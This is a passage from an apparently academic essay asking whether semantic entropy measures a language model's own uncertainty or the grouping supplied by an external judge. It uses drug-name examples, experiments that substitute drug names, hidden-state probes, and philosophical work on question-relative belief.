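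Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that sensitivity to settings is useful because it lets engineers adjust a system to the risks they are willing to take. They distinguish this sensitivity from the choice of the score at which a system declines to answer, which they accept as a legitimate trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. If the score itself changes sharply with the settings, they argue, it is unreliable, and researchers are tempted to report only the settings that worked best. They want researchers to publish the AUROC over a range of each setting, which is close to what Hoche and colleagues did with the clustering threshold.

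The reply is convincing for settings unrelated to meaning, such as the order in which a greedy algorithm reads the answers. It is less convincing when applied to the standard for counting answers as the same, because grouping dates by day measures something different from grouping them by year. A researcher can reasonably demand that the score stay stable once the standard is fixed.

Another objection is that uncertainty concerns what a model believes, not what is true. If a model has learned a falsehood in training, an accurate measure should show that the model is confident. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction in theory and agree that measuring belief is useful for research. But they argue that a measure used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones, so one that accurately shows confidence in a false answer is not a safeguard. They add that researchers already treat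 uncertainty as a guide to truth when they evaluate it by AUROC.

Hoche and several co-authors draw the same distinction in another position paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*, from May 2026. In their September paper, Hoche and colleagues cite it as a warning against confusing the two. Yet they evaluate their own trained judge mainly by how well the resulting scores predict errors, which tests reliability. The 0.116 gain in AUROC is a good reason to use their judge in a system that flags doubtful answers. To show that it also measures disagreement more accurately, they would need to compare its clusters with human groupings, including groupings of wrong answers.

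## Whether the grouping belongs to the model or to the judge

Researchers usually describe semantic entropy as the answering model's uncertainty. A high AUROC can't settle whether this description is right, but a short argument suggests that the number belongs partly to the judge:

1. Answers have an entropy only relative to a partition.
2. The answering model's output is a probability distribution over strings, and it doesn't specify which strings count as one answer.
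3. The judge specifies this.
4. Semantic entropy therefore describes the answering model and the judge together.

### How much the argument proves

Entropy over strings needs no judge, but it still uses a partition, in which every string has its own cluster. Even this partition involves a choice, because a model can often produce the same text from different token sequences, and someone has to decide whether those count as one outcome. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) goes further and merges answers that differ only in capital letters, punctuation and articles before comparing any meanings. Graded methods use similarity scores instead of clusters, and the same argument applies to those scores.

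The judge determines which strings count as one answer, as long as "judge" covers the model that compares the answers, the standard of sameness, the threshold and the clustering algorithm.

It is harder to assess the claim that the model's output doesn't determine whether the grouping belongs to the model or to the judge. Suppose two models both answer a question with "paracetamol" half the time and "acetaminophen" half the time. One model gives the same dose and side effects for both names, while the other gives different ones. Their answers to the original question have identical distributions, so no calculation on those answers alone can show which model treats the names as interchangeable.

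But a model has an output distribution for every prompt, and these two models answer other prompts differently. So the claim is true of the answers to one question but may not hold for the model as a whole. The argument shows only that semantic entropy, as researchers usually calculate it, takes its grouping from the judge. The model may still have a grouping of its own.

Once a researcher has fixed the partition, semantic entropy is a fact about the model, not a matter of opinion. Being 340 kilometres from London is likewise a fact about Paris, even though a distance has to be measured from some other place.

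### One drug under two names

In an invented example, a model answers "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol?" with "paracetamol" five times and "acetaminophen" five times. These are two names for one drug, but in its other answers the model gives them different maximum doses and lists them as separate painkillers.

A judge that matches the two names puts all ten answers in one cluster, and the entropy is 0. Grouping the answers the way the model treats them gives two clusters of five and an entropy of 0.69. Both calculations are correct. The right value is 0 for someone who wants to know what is in the packet, since all ten answers identify the same drug. But 0.69 is better for predicting what the model will do next, because the dose it recommends will depend on which name it produces, and it may fail to warn a user who takes both products that they contain the same drug.

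The judge can also fail to recognize that two answers mean the same thing, even when the model treats them as equivalent. Suppose a model answers a question about the drug in an EpiPen with "adrenaline" five times and "epinephrine" five times, and gives the same further information about either name. If the judge is a small classifier that can't match the two names, it puts the answers in two groups, and the semantic entropy is 0.69. The model isn't undecided, so this value reflects only a gap in the classifier's training.

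In a third case, the model confuses two drugs. Asked for an antihistamine that also treats anxiety, it answers "hydroxyzine" five times and "hydralazine" five times, and treats the names as variants of each other. Hydralazine is a drug for high blood pressure. The model's own grouping gives a semantic entropy of 0, but a patient would want the 0.69 that an accurate judge's grouping gives.

| Answers, five of each | Accurate judge | Model's own grouping | Judge that separates all different names |
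|---|---|---|---|
| "Paracetamol" / "acetaminophen", one drug that the model treats as two | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Adrenaline" / "epinephrine", one drug that the model treats as one | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "Hydroxyzine" / "hydralazine", two drugs that the model treats as one | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The paracetamol case is a version of a puzzle the philosopher Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) explains it with his example of the morning star and the evening star, which are both the planet Venus. "The morning star is the morning star" is uninformative, but "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery. If a name meant only the object it stands for, the two sentences would be equally informative. Frege therefore distinguished a name's reference, the object, from its sense, the way the name presents the object.

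An accurate judge groups drug names by reference. The model's own grouping is closer to a grouping by sense. The match is inexact because Frege thought speakers of a language could share senses, whereas a model may connect or separate names in ways that no speaker would. Frege's distinction between sense and reference explains why both entropy values are legitimate. Reference determines whether an answer is true, but how a speaker uses a name also depends on what the speaker connects it with.

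### Three quantities under one name

It helps to distinguish three things that people might want from semantic entropy.

| Quantity | Answers that should share a cluster | How to check the grouping |
|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty | Those that the model treats as interchangeable | Replace one answer with another and see whether the model's conclusions change |
| The model's uncertainty about our question | Those that answer the question in the same way by public standards | Compare the clusters with people's groupings |
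| A useful predictor of error | Whatever improves the prediction | Measure the AUROC |

In the paracetamol case, the model is uncertain by its own grouping but not about our question. In the hydroxyzine case, the reverse is true. A measure can predict error without matching either kind of uncertainty.

With an accurate judge, the usual procedure measures the model's uncertainty about our question. Some papers make a stronger claim. For example, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, call semantic entropy "an inherent property of the model". That would be true if the entropy were based on the model's own grouping of answers, but they use a separate judge to group them. There are several ways to defend the stronger claim.

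### Whether a good judge is like a thermometer

Whether paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug depends on chemistry and on how people use the words, and no model's behaviour can change that. A judge can therefore be right or wrong about it, but its mistakes don't make the grouping partly a property of the judge, just as a bad thermometer's errors don't make temperature partly a property of the thermometer.

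This is a good defence of the second quantity. It explains why the 0.69 for adrenaline and epinephrine is an error, and why comparing judges with people is worthwhile. But two accurate judges can still disagree because one compares dates by day and the other by year. Unlike thermometer readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit, an entropy by year can't be converted into an entropy by day with a formula, because the result depends on how the days are spread within each year. A researcher therefore has to state the standard as well as use a good judge.

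More importantly, public meaning is the wrong thing to measure if we want to know how the model itself groups answers. The semantic entropy of 0 for paracetamol is correct, but we can't tell from it that the model treats the drug as two different drugs.

Chen and colleagues warn that poor clustering "fractures a single consistent belief into multiple spurious groups" and so inflates the uncertainty. They also argue that uncertainty scores have no ground truth, because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be. These claims are hard to combine, because a researcher can't know that a judge has split one belief without already knowing which answers express it. If "one belief" means one public meaning, researchers can learn this from how people group the answers, but if it means something that the model treats as one, the evidence has to come from the model.

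### Letting the model judge its own answers

One way to get that evidence is to ask the answering model which of its answers mean the same, as Manchingal and colleagues do. In their system, the same predictors produce the candidate answers, their probabilities and their grouping. They contrast this with semantic entropy, which combines one model's samples with an external entailment model.

The predictors are five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged language model. All five are trained on the same training set, but with different settings and different random resamples of the data. The system searches for likely answers to a question and records each adapter's probability for each one. For each pair of answers it needs to compare, it then prompts every adapter to judge whether the two give the same answer to the question. An adapter's output counts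 as yes if it gives "yes" at least as much probability as "no".

These verdicts produce two groupings. In the finer one, an answer joins a cluster only if all five adapters match it with the cluster's representative, its most probable member. The coarser one links any two answers that at least one adapter matches, then puts all answers connected by a chain of links in the same cluster.

The system uses the finer grouping to decide whether to reply with a single answer. Each meaning has a lowest and a highest probability across the adapters, and the highest includes any probability left over for answers the search didn't write out. The system commits to a meaning if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative and the unwritten answers couldn't outweigh it. For example, it could commit to "Paris" if every adapter gave that meaning at least 0.6 and no adapter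 gave any other meaning more than 0.3. Otherwise it presents all the meanings still in contention.

On 500 questions from CoQA, the finer grouping had an average of 2.83 meanings per question and the coarser one had 1.32. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of meanings, so the average semantic entropy is at most 1.04 under the finer grouping and 0.28 under the coarser one. The same adapters judged the same answers in both cases, and the groupings differ only in whether a match requires five votes or one.

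Self-judging therefore doesn't produce one grouping that is clearly the model's own. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the difference between the groupings as a measure of how imprecise meaning is for their set of adapters. They use the finer grouping because the system shouldn't commit to a meaning unless all its adapters agree that the answers grouped under it match.

The finer grouping seems fairly accurate by public standards. On 38% of the questions, at least one cluster contained both an answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. Manchingal and colleagues inspected 40 of these questions by hand. In 31, the fault lay with the reference, which didn't match "Five" to "5", for instance. Seven were real mistakes that merged answers with different levels of detail, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens", and the other two had answers too long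 to classify. If the sample is typical, about 7% of all the questions had a false merge. They didn't check for false splits.

The reason to have the answering model judge its own answers is to find out which ones it treats as the same. Accuracy by public standards isn't reason enough, since an external judge can also be accurate. But the model's reply to a separate prompt may not reveal which answers it treats as the same. A model may say that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug because that statement is common in its training data, and still give a different dose for each. A better test is to replace one wording with the other and see whether the model reaches the same conclusions.

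### What happens when one name replaces another

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They replaced generic drug names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians reviewed the new questions and removed any that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, so the swap must have turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 6.9% of the questions.

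The models also answered multiple-choice questions about which brand name goes with which generic name, and the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. So a model can match two names almost perfectly when asked directly, yet answer other questions differently depending on which name appears in them. Clusters based on its direct judgments would put the two names together, even though it partly treats them as different when answering other questions.

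Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised exam questions, which would help them only with the original wording. They found that 99% of MedQA test questions and 34% of MedMCQA test questions overlapped with a large public training dataset. However, accuracy fell less on MedQA, where memorisation should have caused the larger drop. Brand names are also rarer than generic names in training data, so models may have learned less about drugs under those names. Under either explanation, the names weren't interchangeable for these models. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

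In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to predict whether two drugs interact. For 556 pairs of drugs that didn't appear in its training examples, they replaced both names with synonyms from the database DrugBank, kept everything else the same, and measured how each prediction changed.

| | Only names in the prompt | Names and facts about the drugs |
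|---|---|---|
| Same prediction after the swap | 73% | 85% |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| AUROC with the usual names | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| AUROC with the synonyms | 0.638 | 0.753 |

Liang, Wu and colleagues read each prediction from the model's probabilities, without random sampling, so the changes in prediction come from the names. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no predictions would agree about half the time if each were evenly split, so 73% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The higher agreement in the second column doesn't prove that the model connected the names, because it could have reached the same prediction from the facts, such as the enzymes that process each drug, while largely ignoring the names. They also didn't test whether the model could match the synonyms when asked, so it may never have learned that some of them name the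 same drug.

Ohmer and colleagues dealt with that problem by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase a question template itself and then answer both versions. If the model offers a paraphrase as equivalent to the original, it should give the same answer to both. On questions about medallists in Olympic downhill skiing, its answers to the two versions matched 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when it answered the original wording twice. Random sampling therefore explains only part of the inconsistency.

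This result matters for semantic entropy because researchers normally sample all the answers from one wording of the question. GPT-3.5 would look fairly sure of its skiing answers under one wording, although its own paraphrase of the question often changed them. However, the experiment used a temperature of 0.2, and sampling at 1 would probably have shown more of the variation.

### A test for semantic entropy

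None of these experiments used the substitutions to group sampled answers, but a researcher could combine their designs for that purpose. After the model answers "paracetamol" or "acetaminophen", the researcher would ask follow-up questions about the drug, once with each name. If the model treats the names as interchangeable, its replies should agree across the two names as often as they do when the same questions are asked twice with one name.

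The test also needs a comparison with a different answer, because some replies will agree by chance or because they are true of many drugs. Suppose the model's replies agree 90% of the time when the name stays the same, 80% when "acetaminophen" replaces "paracetamol", and 30% when "ibuprofen" does. The substitution score is then (80 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 0.83. A score of 1 means the two names are fully interchangeable for the model, and 0 means they are no more interchangeable than the names of two different drugs.

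The follow-up questions must be about the drug and not the word, since even someone who knows that both names refer to the same drug gives different answers to "How do you spell paracetamol?" and "How do you spell acetaminophen?" The questions should also have short, fixed answers, such as yes, no or a number. Otherwise the researcher needs another judge to decide whether the follow-up answers mean the same, and the result depends on that judge.

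The test should also include questions that the model gets wrong. Ohmer and colleagues point out that a model can be consistent because it has learned the right answer separately for each wording. So a model that gives the correct dose under both names may not connect them, but a connection is much more likely if it gives the same unusual wrong dose under both.

Even a careful test wouldn't always give a single grouping. A model might treat two names alike when asked about side effects and differently when asked about interactions. The researcher would also have to decide whether a score of 0.83 is high enough to put both names in one cluster. But the evidence would come from what the model does with its answers, and a score well below 1 would show that the model treats answers differently even when an accurate judge groups them together and the entropy is 0.

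### Reading the grouping from hidden states

If the model's own grouping affects its behaviour, its internal computations should contain some trace of that grouping. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. A probe is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability.

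To train one, they sampled ten answers to each question and calculated their discrete semantic entropy. They then chose the cut-off that best divided the entropies into low and high groups, and trained the probe to predict the group from one hidden state. They tried the state at the end of the answer and the one at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

The probes could predict whether entropy was high or low at both points, which Kossen and colleagues interpret as strong evidence that hidden states capture uncertainty about meaning. The probes detected errors less accurately than methods that sample several answers, but on unfamiliar tasks they did better than probes trained directly on which answers were right. Kossen and colleagues had expected semantic entropy to be easier to predict from hidden states than truth, because truth depends on information from outside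 the model.

But the semantic entropies used in training also depended on outside information, because DeBERTa grouped the short answers and GPT-3.5 grouped the long ones. In the paracetamol case, an accurate judge would label the model's hidden state "low entropy", while a judge that couldn't match the names would label it "high entropy". A probe would learn to reproduce whichever labels it received.

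Even if a probe can predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the model may not group answers the way the judge does. A model computes its answers from its hidden states, so those states determine the probabilities of all its possible answers, and therefore the entropy under any fixed grouping. If a judge always separated short answers from long ones, a probe might learn to predict the resulting entropy by detecting when the model's answers will vary in length.

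Comparing probes trained on different judges' groupings of the same answers would be more informative. If one grouping were much easier to predict than the others, that would be some evidence that the model uses it. Kossen and colleagues changed the judge only when they also changed the length of the answers, so their results don't provide this comparison.

Later work hasn't removed the dependence on an outside grouping. Nakkiran and colleagues used add-ons to predict how a model's final answers will be distributed, but these also learned from answers that a chosen function had already grouped. Comparing hidden states directly avoids such training, but the similarity often reflects how two answers end rather than what they mean.

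Chen and colleagues plot the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B as it assesses whether its own answers are true. States in which the model gives "True" a high probability form a dense group, apart from those in which it gives a low one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model sorts its beliefs into clusters. But the model calculates the probability of "True" from its hidden states, so we should expect some separation. The plot also groups answers by confidence, so "Paris" and "paracetamol" could appear side by side if the model is sure of both. It doesn't show which answers mean the same thing.

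Stronger evidence would come from changing the model's hidden states. A researcher could replace its internal representation of "paracetamol" with the one for "acetaminophen" while the model answers a question about the dose. If the reply stayed the same across many such questions, but changed when the replacement came from "ibuprofen", that would be evidence that the model itself groups the first two names together, and it would not depend on any judge's labels.

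### Uncertainty about a question

A partition that comes from outside the model might not be a defect. Philosophers traditionally treat belief as a relation between a believer and a proposition. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, describe a recent alternative, in which belief relates a believer, a question and an answer to that question. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, and Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, defend versions of this view. Here, a question is a partition of the possible worlds. If every belief is relative to a partition, then presumably uncertainty is too, and a researcher who groups answers by year is measuring uncertainty about the year.

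Hoek supports the view with a story about Juliet, who comes home to a note that someone has called. Only the last four digits of the caller's number, 6300, are legible. She recognises the number as Romeo's and hurries to his house. When nobody answers the door, she goes to a phone booth to call him, but can't remember the last four digits of his number. If she believes that Romeo's number ends in 6300, it is odd that she can't dial it, and if she doesn't, it is odd that she went to his house.

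Hoek's solution is that she faces two different questions. She can answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" A belief guides a person's actions only when they face the question it answers. According to Hoek, the question a decision raises must divide the possibilities finely enough that, within each group, each available option has a fixed value. For someone choosing wine for a dinner party, "What's for dinner?" may divide them finely enough, because the value of each wine depends only on the food.

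This account supports treating the model's uncertainty about our question as a real quantity rather than a poor substitute for uncertainty that involves no question. It also fits the idea that the user's decision should determine how finely the judge groups the answers.

Yalcin's account doesn't let the person asking set the partition alone. According to Kipper and colleagues, Yalcin uses the partition to represent how finely the believer distinguishes possibilities, and finer distinctions take more resources to encode. The question therefore has to be one the believer can answer using its own distinctions. A model that treats paracetamol and acetaminophen as separate drugs doesn't divide the possibilities as the accurate judge does, even if the judge puts all ten of the model's answers in one cluster.

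Juliet's story also weakens the case for self-judging. She is much like the models that matched brand and generic drug names in a direct test but gave different answers to exam questions. On Hoek's view, "Are these the same drug?" and "What should this patient take?" are different questions, and the answer to the first may not guide the answer to the second. So if a model is asked separately whether two answers mean the same, its verdict may not reflect how it grouped the possibilities when it answered the original question.

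Even in an invented story, it can be hard to determine which question someone faces. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Juliet's decision at home actually raises the question "Was it Romeo who called?", because someone else's number could also end in 6300. A researcher inferring the question behind a real user's prompt has much less information.

Kipper and colleagues also object to a rule in Hoek's theory that has a direct counterpart in semantic entropy. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. For example, "What's the month?" is part of "What's the date?" Hoek's rule is that anyone who believes an answer to the larger question also believes what follows from it about the smaller one. The counterpart is that merging clusters never raises semantic entropy. If a model always gives the same date, its entropy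 is 0 when the judge groups answers by date, so it is also 0 when the judge groups them by month.

Their counterexample is a man called Chip, who knows that the security code on his bank card is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, and 107 is prime. The rule therefore implies that Chip believes his code is prime, but he may never have worked this out.

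The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose a researcher gives a model Chip's card details, asks for the code ten times, and gets "107" every time. If the judge groups the answers by whether the number is prime, the entropy is 0. But if the researcher asks the model ten times whether the code is prime, it might answer yes six times and no four times, for an entropy of 0.67. Regrouping the answers to one question doesn't always measure the model's uncertainty about another, even when the regrouping is logically correct.

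Researchers could check how often this happens with ordinary questions. For example, they could repeatedly ask a model for the date BSkyB's digital service launched and group the answers by year, then repeatedly ask it for only the year. If the entropies differ, the second is the better measure of the model's uncertainty about the year. Asking for only the year also leaves the judge very little to decide, because it only has to match four-digit years.
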